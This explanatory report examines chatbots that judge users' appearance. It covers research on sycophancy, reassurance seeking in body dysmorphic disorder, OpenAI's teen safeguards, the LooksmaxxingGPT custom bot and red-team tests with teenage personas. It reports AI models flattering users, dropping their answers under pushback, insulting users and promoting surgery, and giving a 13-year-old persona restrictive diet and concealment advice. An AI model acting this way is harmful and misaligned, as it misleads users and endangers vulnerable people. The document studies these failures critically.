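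The training data also suggest that flattery and echoed self-criticism may have different causes. In rated pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, of the kind that developers train on, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred replies were also slightly more likely to hedge, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. Raters' preference for validation is therefore a direct reason for flattery, though the difference is small. A model may go along with "I know I'm ugly" simply because the user asked what to do about it and the model answered the question.

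### Why users don't notice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then tested how people respond to this behaviour in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or disagreed. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

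People who received affirming replies rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right, depending on the experiment. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated those replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and often described the chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A user's feeling that a chatbot has been honest is therefore weak evidence that it has. Someone who already thinks they are unattractive might find a harsh verdict honest because it matches what they believe, but the experiments did not test this.

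One experiment varied both the verdict and the tone of the reply, which was either warm and human-sounding or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how much an affirming reply changed people's judgment of the conflict. If the same holds for appearance, a flattering verdict would mislead people as much in a neutral tone as in a warm one.

The researchers left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as agreement. This complicates the view that a chatbot should only describe what is in the photo. If someone writes "I look awful in this" and the chatbot only describes the lighting and the shirt, they may conclude that it agrees.

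### What pushes a reply either way

**Wording** has the best experimental support, but only in text. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of a conflict with what they told the person involved. The models often moved from blaming the person to clearing them, and moved the other way significantly less often. Two models moved toward blame at a rate of only about 4%. This suggests that models tend to comfort people by default. The paper also concludes that emotional context strengthens sycophancy.

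A chatbot might also judge a face more favourably when the user calls it "my face" rather than "a face". *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research in which models gave more favourable feedback when users claimed a piece of work as their own. The evidence on how wording affects judgments of appearance is anecdotal, such as reports of people asking to be rated "really harshly".

A **persona** is a character that the user or the app's developer asks the model to play, such as a blunt stylist or a supportive friend. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) describes a large text-based test of personas. The test gave 13 models 275 characters and 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement, then compared the replies with those of a generic assistant. Software scored each reply as agreeing, partly agreeing or disagreeing, mainly by looking for key words. The test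 can measure whether an agreeable character agrees more, but not whether a blunt one judges faces better. Klem and Peters also cite evidence that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

A chatbot can raise or lower its rating when a user objects to it. A user who gets a 7 might reply "you're just being polite" and receive a 5, or reply "that's mean" and receive an 8. Klem and Peters cite a test in which models dropped their original answers for the user's in 58.2% of cases. That test used mainly factual questions, and models may change their answers more or less easily on matters of taste. But if a user keeps objecting until the score feels right, the final score mostly reflects the user's own expectations.

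**Memory** could have the same effect without the user typing anything. If an app has saved "hates her nose", a later question about a jacket might prompt a remark about her profile. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases during the April 2025 episode, but that it has no evidence of a general effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which testers give each model a fixed set of background notes, ask it the same question under different conditions, and mark in advance which of the user's claims deserve agreement. It is plausible that memory influences what chatbots say about appearance, but there is no direct evidence.

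Customised chatbots such as LooksmaxxingGPT depend on **operator instructions**. In April 2025, OpenAI changed such instructions as a stopgap, which it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. This is some evidence that the instructions matter, although OpenAI gives no measurements.

Klem and Peters provide indirect evidence. They sent the same conflicts to four models, once through the interface that programmers use and three times through the public app, where companies add instructions and filters. ChatGPT's combined rate for four kinds of social sycophancy was 81.6% in the app and 63.6% through the programmers' interface. Claude's rates were 63.8% and 45.4%, and Gemini's were 57.4% and 47.1%. DeepSeek's rate was lower in the app, at 60.5% compared with 68.3%. The study doesn't show which feature of the apps caused the differences, but it suggests that researchers who test a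 chatbot only through the programmers' interface may misjudge how it treats ordinary users.

Safety training might produce generic reassurance. If developers reward gentle replies to people who seem distressed, a model could learn to answer any negative remark about a body with "you're beautiful just as you are". Grandas and colleagues suggested something similar as one possible reason for chatbots' generous scores, but no experiment seems to have isolated this effect. Such a reply would be poor support even if developers meant it kindly. Behounek reports that Hemendinger advises parents against telling an anxious teenager "you look beautiful", because that is not the time to try to disprove the teenager's beliefs.

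All of these studies used text, and there may be no published test that keeps a photo of a face or body fixed while varying what the user says about their own looks. A researcher could build one by adapting the paired conflicts in *ELEPHANT*. They could send the same photo three times, with "I think I look good here", with "I know I look bad here" and with no comment, and ask for a rating each time. If the first message raised the rating compared with no comment and the second lowered it, the chatbot would be agreeing with the user. If both messages raised it, the chatbot would be reassuring the user regardless of what they believed.

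Repeated runs would matter here too, because Klem and Peters found that an app's three replies to the same prompt all received the same label only 76% of the time on three of their four measures.

### Whether asking for harshness gets honesty

A chatbot asked for a brutal rating can comply by lowering every score and describing the same features in harsher words. The request gives it no new information about the face. Many people who distrust compliments from chatbots ask for these ratings, believing that the model is politely withholding an honest opinion and that a blunt prompt will reveal it.

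The closest evidence comes from *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *ELEPHANT*. The researchers asked models to judge 4,000 posts from the Reddit forum, including 2,000 in which voters had blamed the writer. They measured two kinds of error before and after adding a request for "direct advice, even if critical". A missed fault means the model cleared someone voters had blamed, and false blame means it blamed someone voters had cleared. Each cell shows the rate before and after the request.

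| Model | Missed faults | False blame | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 41% | 5% → 10% | 72% → 75% |
| Llama 70B | 44% → 32% | 14% → 22% | 71% → 73% |
| Mistral 24B | 56% → 28% | 13% → 37% | 65% → 67% |
| Llama 17B | 34% → 8% | 38% → 77% | 64% → 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% → 17% | 44% → 66% | 60% → 57% |
| Llama 8B | 65% → 28% | 21% → 61% | 57% → 56% |
| Average | 48% → 26% | 23% → 46% | 65% → 64% |

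On average, the request roughly halved the missed faults and doubled the false blame, while accuracy hardly changed. The models mostly found fault more often, without getting better at identifying who deserved it. For Claude and Gemini, which are not in the table, none of the prompts the researchers tried improved on the default by the study's main measure.

A critical verdict also became less trustworthy. On average, 72% of the models' "at fault" verdicts agreed with the voters before the request, and 64% did afterwards. A user who asks for criticism should therefore give each criticism less weight, because the request itself makes the model more critical. A favourable verdict, however, is slightly more trustworthy after such a request. Calculated from the average error rates, the share of "not at fault" verdicts that matched the voters' rose from about 62% to 68%.

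The top half of the table gives some support for blunt prompts. The three models that were most accurate to begin with all improved by two or three points. GPT-4o missed noticeably fewer faults with only a small increase in false blame, as one would expect if it had been suppressing some correct criticism. Current models are stronger than any in the table, so they may benefit too. But the request was only for direct advice. Asking a chatbot to be brutal goes further and may lead to more false blame.

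*ELEPHANT* found that it is hard to make models moderately frank through instructions. When the researchers told models to be less validating, the replies dropped all affirmation, even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o then accepted the user's framing in only about 2% of advice questions, compared with 60% for people, and it validated users' feelings more often than with no instruction.

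In the Qoves study, GPT-5.3's attractiveness scores for faces were on average 1.4 points higher than people's. If a request for harshness lowered every score by exactly 1.4 points, the average would match the human raters', which would be an improvement, but the order of the faces would stay the same. A user who knew about the gap could also subtract 1.4 without asking the chatbot to be cruel. The word "harshly" doesn't specify how much to subtract, and if the model took off 2.5 points, its scores would be 1.1 too low on average.

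A blunt prompt could still separate faces that politeness has pushed up to the same score, which subtraction can't do. Most of GPT's scores were 4s and 5s. Suppose that politeness raises two faces to a 4, although a panel would give one a 2 and the other a 3. If the blunt prompt led to different scores, the user would learn of a difference that the default scores had hidden. The reply would then include more of the information the model had taken from the photo, although the prompt itself would add none about the face.

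A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would give a chatbot photos that a panel had already rated and ask for scores in four ways: with no instruction about tone, kindly, harshly, and as a prediction of the panel's average. They would repeat each request in new chats and compare the scores with the panel's. If harshness only lowered the scores, their correlation with the panel's averages would stay near 0.75, as it was for GPT in the Qoves study. If harshness removed praise that had been hiding real differences, the correlation would rise. If asking directly for a prediction of the panel's average worked as well as the harsh prompt, users would not need to ask for harshness to get accurate scores.

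Lists of faults need a separate test, because a chatbot can always find something to criticise. Researchers could use pairs of photos that differ in one detail, such as a stain on a collar. With a useful blunt prompt, the chatbot would report more of the real stains without reporting stains on clean collars. Remarks such as "weak chin" are harder to check, and a harsh prompt probably produces many of them.

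Other requests may reduce flattery without asking the chatbot to be harsh. Cheng and colleagues took posts by people who were at fault and rewrote them in the third person. GPT-4o had validated the writers 76 percentage points more often than people did, and the rewriting reduced that gap to 32 points. However, GPT-4o also accepted the writer's framing slightly more often. Asking for two opposite perspectives reduced that problem, though the researchers doubt that people want two opposing answers on a sensitive subject. Someone choosing a profile picture may not mind, and could ask for the best case for and against each photo, then check whether the reasons refer to things they can see.

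## What appearance feedback does to the people who ask for it

The accuracy of a chatbot's verdict doesn't determine whether it harms the person who asked. Finding out which replies do harm requires following the people who read them, and few researchers have done that. Clinicians have described patients who ask chatbots about their looks, and a few studies have covered people who talked to chatbots about their bodies or looked at AI-altered pictures of themselves. Older research on body dysmorphic disorder and eating disorders covers reassurance, checking and comparison, but not chatbots.

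No published trial appears to have measured how people felt before and after receiving a chatbot's score or verdict on their own photo. Most warnings about harm are therefore extrapolated from the older research.

### How one answer leads to another question

A man who fears his nose is crooked might upload a selfie, ask whether it looks crooked, and read that it looks straight. His anxiety falls. An hour later he wonders whether the angle hid the bend, so he takes a photo from the other side and asks again.

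The relief keeps him asking. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means that people repeat a behaviour because it removes something unpleasant. According to *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders*, reassurance seeking becomes a problem when the person still needs reassurance after getting an answer, because they doubt that the answer was sincere or any good. Someone who asks about a jacket, believes the reply and goes out doesn't have this problem.

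People can doubt reassurance from a relative and from a chatbot for different reasons. Emily Hemendinger, the Colorado therapist, told Hastings that a person with body dysmorphic disorder may think, "Well, I don't believe them, because they're my mom." A chatbot has no such loyalty, and the psychologist Toni Pikoos, whose comments BDD Foundation summarises, thinks users trust it partly because it has nothing to gain. Its reassurance might last longer for that reason. But users also know that chatbots flatter people, and scores that change between attempts give an anxious person another reason for doubt.

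Repeatedly asking friends and relatives about one's appearance strains those relationships, and according to the review of eating disorders, the strain lowers the quality of later feedback. Asking a chatbot instead at least avoids burdening them.

### Why "yes, you do" doesn't end it

Interviews with people who have body dysmorphic disorder suggest that they might still have reason to ask again after a reply confirms their fear. For *A qualitative exploration of the lived experiences of Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Brennan, Rossell and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 adults. One had dreaded finding a visible flaw but had also wanted to find it, because certainty was "actually a relief" after so much doubt. Another kept photos as evidence that the flaw was real, and felt some release on checking that it was still there.

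A harsh answer, like a reassuring one, can bring relief that wears off. One participant used to go to the mirror 50 times a day, take photos and videos in different rooms and lighting, and ask family and friends. Even after a month without change, this person still dreaded a change the next day. If a chatbot said that someone's nose was slightly crooked, that would settle the question only for that photo, and it would raise new ones, such as how crooked the nose is and whether other people notice.

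Some people who ask for feedback may be looking for criticism. In *Maternal Accommodation of Adolescent Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Hogg, Krebs and colleagues (2024) suggest that people with the disorder might sometimes seek reassurance to confirm their poor opinion of themselves and so keep that opinion consistent, though the study did not test this. If that is right, such a person would respond to a chatbot's compliment by asking again with a blunter prompt.

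Any detailed answer, kind or harsh, also directs attention to the feature. A widely used model of body dysmorphic disorder, by the psychiatrist David Veale, describes people who come to see themselves as an ugly object and judge their whole self by one defect. *Mental Imagery of the Self in Body Dysmorphic Disorder* gives the example of a person who experiences himself as "a walking nose". Close inspection may make things worse even for people without the disorder. *Gazing at facial features increases dissociation and decreases attractiveness ratings* reports an experiment in which staring at facial features lowered the attractiveness ratings given by women without the disorder. A chatbot that lists a user's faults could encourage similar staring, though the experiment did not involve lists or chatbots.

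Feedback that lists faults in a person's appearance often comes with suggested remedies. Kelly Gough, a clinical psychologist and a director of the Australian Psychological Society, told The Sunday Telegraph that he feared users of self-rating apps would move from skincare to injectables and then surgery if their ratings did not rise. The review *New perspectives in the treatment of body dysmorphic disorder* reports that cosmetic procedures typically turn out badly for people with the disorder and often worsen their symptoms.

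### How well the cycle holds up

The idea of a reassurance cycle comes largely from obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people perform rituals to relieve intrusive fears. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* follows a model in which asking for reassurance is one way people try to reduce the anxiety an obsession causes. Clinicians extend the idea to body dysmorphic disorder because the two conditions are closely related, but the best test among adolescents gave it only weak support.

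Hogg and colleagues studied 131 patients aged 13 to 18 at a specialist clinic in London. They asked the mothers how much they accommodated the disorder, for example by reassuring their child or helping them avoid feared situations. Every mother did so in some way, and 74% did at least one such thing daily. But the correlation between accommodation and clinicians' ratings of the disorder's severity was only 0.18, so one accounted for about 3% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.42 across 41 studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation.

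The mothers' behaviour before treatment also didn't predict how severe the disorder was afterwards among the 76 patients with results. Hogg and colleagues had expected it to. They suggest that reassurance may not bring even temporary relief in body dysmorphic disorder, in which case it couldn't reward patients for asking.

There are other explanations for this result. The questionnaire counted reassurance together with things like changing the family's routines, so the total is a poor measure of reassurance alone. In the 47 families with data, mothers accommodated less by the end of treatment, and therapists may have encouraged this. Patients also ask friends and search online, which a mother's answers would miss. Still, the result is a reason to be less sure that every "you look fine" worsens the disorder.

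The review describes a study that followed female college students over time and found that reassurance seeking predicted eating disorder symptoms. However, the study measured a general habit of seeking reassurance, not questions about weight or shape. A third factor, such as low self-esteem, could lead to both the habit and the symptoms.

### What treatment does instead

Therapists try to break the link between fear about appearance and asking for feedback on it. Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues describe cognitive behavioural therapy with exposure and response prevention as the first-line treatment for body dysmorphic disorder. Patients face a feared situation (exposure) without performing their usual ritual (response prevention).

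Treatment at the London clinic took an average of about 17 weekly sessions. Patients first learned how the disorder and anxiety work, then ranked their rituals and the situations they avoided, worked through the list, and planned for relapses. The man worried about his nose might begin by sitting in a brightly lit café without checking his reflection in his phone. Later he might let someone photograph him from the side and not ask how he looks. These exercises would teach him that the distress passes even if he leaves the question unanswered.

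Between 40% and 79% of adolescents responded to treatment in the studies that Hogg and colleagues cite. The lower figure comes from a small randomised trial, and the higher from a study without random assignment in which some patients also took medication.

Both "it looks straight" and "it's slightly crooked" answer the question that the therapist is helping him leave alone. Asking how he feels, as Hemendinger recommends, avoids answering it. But this isn't exposure therapy, and if he comes back every evening to discuss how he feels about his nose, the conversation may have become the new ritual.

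### How many people this concerns

According to Brennan and colleagues, body dysmorphic disorder affects roughly 1.7 to 2.9% of the general population and is about equally common in men and women. Hogg and colleagues give 1.7 to 3.6% for adolescents. The disorder begins at an average age of 16.4, though the patients at the London clinic, who had severe cases, recalled it starting at 12.3 on average. Many people therefore develop it at an age when OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers would apply.

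These percentages are shares of people. People with the disorder could send a much larger share of the questions, because someone caught in the cycle asks far more often than someone choosing a shirt. For example, if 2 users in 100 had the disorder and each asked about their looks 30 times a month, while the other 98 each asked once, those two would send 60 of the 158 questions, or 38%.

### What clinicians say about chatbots

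The clinicians' warnings are expert opinion, based on their patients and on the older research. Hemendinger says that looksmaxxing, the online culture of optimising one's looks, can lead to depression, anxiety and low self-esteem, and that some teenagers start staying at home because they don't think they look good enough. She told Behounek that how much time an interest in appearance takes up is a good sign of whether it has become a problem. For bigger changes, such as procedures, she suggests asking whether one change would make the person happy or whether they would keep looking for more to fix.

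Dawn Branley-Bell, a Northumbria psychologist, points out that a rating differs from a magazine picture because it judges the user's own face. A person who is already anxious might take a low score as fact and respond by severely restricting food or exercising too much. But The Korea Times, which reports her views, says that no direct research yet shows that AI ratings cause such behaviour, and that eating disorders have many causes. She also raises the possibility that an abusive partner could use a low score to humiliate someone, though there is no direct evidence of that either.

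Kitty Newman, who runs the BDD Foundation, thinks shame makes it easier for people with body dysmorphic disorder to ask about their appearance online than in person. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about eating disorders and sorted the risks of generative AI into seven categories, including reinforcing people's negative beliefs about themselves and encouraging excessive focus on the body.

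The experts largely agree, but their opinions aren't independent. Most have learned the same account of reassurance and checking, and would use it to interpret a patient's chatbot use. Their reports are good evidence that some patients use chatbots as part of a ritual, but they can't show that the chatbot left those patients worse off than a mirror or a search engine would have.

### What studies of AI have measured

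In *Private Yet Social* (2024), 26 people with eating disorders spent 10 days using WellnessBot, a chatbot designed to support recovery. They said talking to it about their experiences made them feel empowered. The researchers also found harmful replies that participants had not noticed, partly because they trusted the chatbot. A survey of how participants felt about the conversations would have missed those replies.

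In *Exploring Body Image Awareness With a Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agent*, Zhang et al. (2025) tried a different agent, meant to help young adults reflect on their bodies. Participants saw it as available and non-judgmental, but keeping them engaged was difficult. Neither this agent nor WellnessBot was built to rate photos, so the two studies are more useful as evidence of what a chatbot could offer instead of a rating.

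Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026), in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, reviewed eight studies of beauty filters and avatars, which show people an altered version of themselves. They conclude that appearance anxiety arises mainly when people see a gap between their real and ideal selves, compare the two, and come to view their own bodies as an observer would. This evidence is relevant to chatbots that return a "glow-up" version of someone's selfie, since they do much the same as a filter. It is less relevant to a score alone, such as 6 out of 10, which gives the user no image to compare with. None of the eight studies directly measured positive body image, so they would not have recorded any benefit of that kind. The review could also easily have missed a study of scores, because its search terms covered filters and avatars but not ratings.

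Other researchers have examined the replies without following users. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an eating disorder forum, without photos, to three models that anyone can download. They asked each question alone and with 16 short biographies of the supposed user. High-risk replies were about twice as common without a biography. Explicit signs of an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 percentage points.

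The AI model Claude graded the replies by their likely effect on a vulnerable person. This is a reasonable way to compare chatbots, but it relies on assumed effects, and measuring the actual effects would require a study of users.

### Criticism, and being told one is overweight

Brennan and colleagues summarise interviews with eight people who said they had body dysmorphic disorder and who named bullying and criticism of their looks among its origins. These memories can't establish the cause, because the researchers didn't interview people who suffered the same remarks and stayed well. A bully's remark in front of a class also differs from a private answer an adult asked for. But someone who was bullied or criticised this way may take a chatbot's "a bit heavy" as the same insult, however neutrally it is phrased.

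The case for candour is stronger when someone doesn't realise that their weight is a health risk. Many people don't recognise that they are overweight. A verdict helps them only if it is correct and new to them, and if they respond in a way that improves their health.

Even a purpose-built program can misjudge whether someone is overweight, and an accurate verdict isn't necessarily helpful. A person who types "do I look fat?" is already thinking about their weight, so "yes" may tell them little that is new. The same answer might lead one person to book a check-up and another to stop eating properly, and a chatbot would need to know much more about a user to predict how they will react.

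A larger body doesn't rule out an eating disorder, so being overweight doesn't by itself make it safe to give someone weight-loss advice. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the supposed user's BMI affected the safety of the replies more than race or gender did. They think the models may be relying on a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women. If so, a heavier person with an eating disorder could get a less careful answer, and a photo that shows their size could have the same effect as a stated BMI.

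### People who say it helped

Al-Sibai reports, with some alarm, that the ChatGPT users in the Washington Post's story were mostly pleased with what it told them. Their accounts deserve the same weight as the clinicians' accounts of patients, because both come from a few people who weren't chosen at random.

Much of the useful feedback concerned hair, clothes and make-up. Hemendinger considers changing these a healthy form of self-expression, and she thinks chatbots could be helpful in some areas. Brennan and colleagues describe a study of eight people with body dysmorphic disorder in which covering a flaw with make-up brought relief, but checking the mirror could be very distressing. Advice on concealer might therefore help someone with the disorder get through a party but also strengthen their belief that they need it.

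A chatbot might also prompt someone to see a doctor. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, wrote scripts for ten invented users aged 10 to 15 and ran them on ChatGPT 3.5 and an early Claude model. The chatbots suggested talking to trusted adults and health professionals, and discouraged drastic action. But they did not ask for more information or point to regulated sources such as the NHS, and some of their advice encouraged restriction. Both models are long out of date, and the study involved no real adolescents, so we don't know whether they would follow the advice.

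Other chatbots instead discourage users from seeking medical help. An opinion piece in Psychiatric Times (2025) quotes a character on Character.AI, a site where users chat with invented personalities, as saying, "Doctors don't know anything about eating disorders." The people who most need a referral may prefer such a reply. Experts consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) warned that people whose disorder feels like part of who they are may avoid ordinary care and look for AI support that doesn't challenge them.

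Chatbots may be more useful to therapists, who could use them to help patients stop asking about their looks. Few clinicians know how to give exposure therapy for body dysmorphic disorder, and ranking a patient's feared situations for it takes time. Jaroszewski and colleagues set out to test whether GPT-5 could draft these rankings.

Users' reports of relief are hard to interpret, because a person who got a sensible answer and a person at the start of the reassurance cycle would both say that they felt better. The person in the cycle comes back with the same question, but testimonials rarely record that.

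### A trial that could tell

Researchers could recruit adults who want feedback on a photo and randomly assign each to one kind of reply. Some would get a frank verdict with a margin of error, some reassurance, some a description of the photo, and some a refusal with a question about why they asked. A comparison group would get only a comment on the photo's background. The researchers would measure body satisfaction before the reply, ten minutes after it, the next day and a month later. They would also count how often people went back to the chatbot, or turned to another app or a friend, for more feedback.

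If the reassurance cycle is real, a study's results will depend on when it measures them. Ten minutes after hearing "you look fine", people should feel better than those who got a refusal. A month later, the vulnerable among them should feel no better and should have asked more often. A study that stopped after ten minutes would miss these later effects and conclude that reassurance works.

Researchers could have a panel rate every participant's photo, then randomly choose who sees their rating. Comparing people who got high ratings with people who got low ones would not be enough, since the two groups differ in other ways. The researchers could then check whether seeing a 4 does more harm than seeing a 7 does good. They could also tell half of the participants that the rating came from an AI and half that it came from people, to test Branley-Bell's claim that a machine's number feels more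 objective.

Such a trial would need about 390 people in each of its five groups, or nearly 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. If 2% of participants had body dysmorphic disorder, each group would include about eight people with the condition, far too few to show how a verdict affects the people clinicians worry about most.

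A separate trial would have to recruit people with the disorder, and no ethics committee should let researchers give them harsh verdicts. The trial could instead compare gentler replies, such as a description and a question about feelings, while the participants were in treatment. Therapists could see how often the participants asked again and step in if a reply made things worse.

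## Whether the rules hold in use

OpenAI instructs its models to take extra care with teenagers' body image, but this helps a teenager only if ChatGPT identifies the user as a teenager and the model follows the instruction. Other companies and individuals can build chatbots on OpenAI's models. In 2025, one of these chatbots judged people's looks far more harshly than ChatGPT normally does, and OpenAI displayed it in its store.

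### LooksmaxxingGPT

The chatbot was LooksmaxxingGPT, the one with a reported 700,000 conversations. It was a custom GPT, which OpenAI's *Custom GPTs* (2025) describes as a version of ChatGPT with a builder's own instructions and, optionally, files or tools. Anyone can make one, and a developer called "Ant" made this one to analyse faces and rate them on the forums' PSL scale. White reported in *OpenAI featured chatbot is pushing extreme surgeries to “subhuman” men* that it was sixth in the "Lifestyle" section of a page linked from ChatGPT's sidebar.

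The bot gave similar advice to two men whose scores differed by about four points. It scored the man it called "subhuman" at 2.5 to 3.0, proposed at least eight procedures, put the cost of the facial surgery at $50,000 to $200,000, and told him the results could bring him up to 7 or 7.5. When asked what he could do without surgery, it kept telling him that women would ignore and reject him. It told the other man, whom it had already rated at about 7, that he was "one or two upgrades away" from a higher tier, and the upgrades were jaw implants and eye surgery.

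According to VICE, the bot gave Amanda Hoover of Business Insider a 5 for a photo with no makeup and an odd smile, and a higher rating for one with lipstick and better lighting. When she asked for tips on "hardmaxxing", the forums' word for medical procedures, it suggested Botox. These conversations come from journalists, who tend to report the most striking replies, so they can't show what most users were told.

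They do suggest that a builder's instructions can override a model's usual tendency to score generously. Without such instructions, the chatbots in the Qoves study scored faces higher than people did, though that study used later models and different faces. PC Gamer's *OpenAI removes incredibly grim, previously recommended chatbot suggesting invasive surgeries to men* speculates that the creator used forum posts as training data. But the underlying model had probably already been trained on plenty of forum slang, so a short instruction to give PSL ratings might have been enough to produce it. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the bot's instructions and files.

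### Who is responsible for a custom chatbot

White first posted about the bot on 31 May 2025 and reported it to OpenAI. On 2 June, according to PC Gamer, OpenAI replied that it had reviewed the content and "decided to not take action". By 5 June it had removed the bot. Neither account gives a reason for the change, so it is unclear whether OpenAI decided on a second look that the bot broke a rule or reacted to the publicity. Nobody seems to have reported since then that the bot has returned.

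"Ant" chose the bot's purpose and wrote its instructions, but OpenAI supplied the model, hosted the bot and showed it to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI had also said that it reviewed custom GPTs against its usage policies, and that those on its store page went through additional automated and human review. It could reasonably say that it can't read every conversation with every custom bot, but that excuse is much weaker for the top six in a category, which one employee could try out in an afternoon.

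*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) had already found that a search for "girlfriend" in the store brought up several romantic chatbots, although OpenAI's policy banned them. Looks-rating bots are a harder case because no rule explicitly forbids them. Ghosh's *Appearance Analyst*, for example, advertises a custom GPT that scores users out of 10 and gives tips on looking their best. If OpenAI removed LooksmaxxingGPT for its insults and for promoting surgery, a politer bot could presumably keep giving scores.

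OpenAI puts more of the burden on companies that use its models in their own apps. The *Under 18 API Guidance* requires those serving minors to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and suitable for their age. Suggested steps include content filters, monitoring and, where appropriate, age checks. OpenAI makes developers "solely responsible" for legal compliance but reserves the right to audit them, and it can suspend those who break the rules seriously or repeatedly. The guidance doesn't say how often it audits them. A parent whose child gets a cruel rating may not know which company's model produced it.

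### Deciding who is a teenager

ChatGPT's stricter rules for teenagers depend on knowing which users are teenagers. The simplest evidence of age is the birthdate a user gives when signing up, but a child can invent one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) reports that researchers who opened accounts found no effective check on the birthdate they entered.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a separate model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use. If the estimate is that the user is probably a minor, or is uncertain, ChatGPT adds protections, including against content that promotes extreme beauty standards or body shaming.

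The signals OpenAI lists concern the person using the account, who may not be the person in the photo. If a 45-year-old mother uploads a picture of her 14-year-old son and asks for a score, an accurate estimate of her age would still select the rules for adults. The model would have to infer the boy's age from the picture or from what she wrote.

OpenAI's age-estimation system can mistake a teenager for an adult. The Decoder, relaying a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026, says this happened in about 12% of cases. It also reports about 100 million users under 18 a week, so some 12 million teenagers a week could get the adult rules. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate, and the reported one may be out of date, since the company said it was still improving the system. The news reports were about access to erotic content, but the age estimate also determines who gets the protections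 against body shaming.

ChatGPT's age detection can also treat an adult as a teenager. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this has happened to some users, but no one seems to have published how often it happens. OpenAI lets them restore full access by confirming their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification service. Some object to this on privacy grounds, and a selfie is an unfortunate thing to require of someone who came to ChatGPT because they hate how they look in photos.

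A more cautious setting misses fewer teenagers but tends to flag more adults by mistake. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the system misses 12 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults (an invented figure), 45 adults will join the 88 teenagers it caught, and about a third of the people under the teenage rules will be adults.

For appearance ratings, mistaking a teenager for an adult is probably worse than mistaking an adult for a teenager. An adult who is wrongly refused a score loses little and can appeal. A 15-year-old who gets the adult rules has no reason to complain, so this error will produce fewer complaints even if it is more common.

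Even when a teenager is classified correctly, the model may not follow the rules for teenagers. If 88% of teenagers got the right rules and the model followed them in 90% of its replies to those teenagers (another invented figure), it would handle about 79% of teenagers' requests as OpenAI intended.

### Tests with teenage personas

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o. Its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One of them, "Sophie", was unhappy with her appearance and increasingly fixated on losing weight. The researchers prepared 20 text prompts for each persona, and Sophie's covered topics such as dieting and hiding her eating habits. Within 25 minutes of her registering, ChatGPT had given her a dangerously restrictive diet plan and advice on hiding her eating from her family.

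The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API and marked the replies by hand. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. The rate was highest for eating disorders, at 264 of 400 (66%). Nearly half of the harmful replies also offered a follow-up, such as a more personalised plan. The researchers compared the 66% with 41% in their 2023 study and concluded that safety on eating disorders had not improved.

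The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported, in a story carried by PBS, that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI responded that it was still refining how the chatbot can "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations", according to Value the Markets' *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens*.

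The researchers wrote the prompts to probe for failures, so the 53% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT harms teenagers in ordinary use. The 400 replies about eating disorders came from only 20 prompts, and a different 20 could have given quite a different figure. Requests through the programmers' interface don't come from an account with a registered age, so the 1,200 replies are weak evidence about the rules for teenagers. The recorded conversations are better evidence because the accounts were registered to 13-year-olds, but there was only one conversation for each persona.

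OpenAI has since introduced parental controls, its principles for users under 18, age prediction and several newer models. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test since these changes. The original test didn't cover photos, so it can't show whether ChatGPT would have given Sophie a score for a selfie. It does show that a model can warn about a risk and still provide what the user asked for.

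### How often models break their developers' rules

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested written rules more broadly. They split the published behaviour rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into separate statements and had a model write 20 prompts to test each one. They ran 16 models from six developers on the prompts. In the main comparison, a developer's own model answered the prompts and judged whether the answers followed that developer's rules.

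Anthropic's model complied with its company's rules in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. OpenAI's model, grading its own responses, marked about a quarter as breaking OpenAI's rules. Google's result is the hardest to interpret because the rules used for its model came from a 2022 document about an earlier chatbot, Sparrow.

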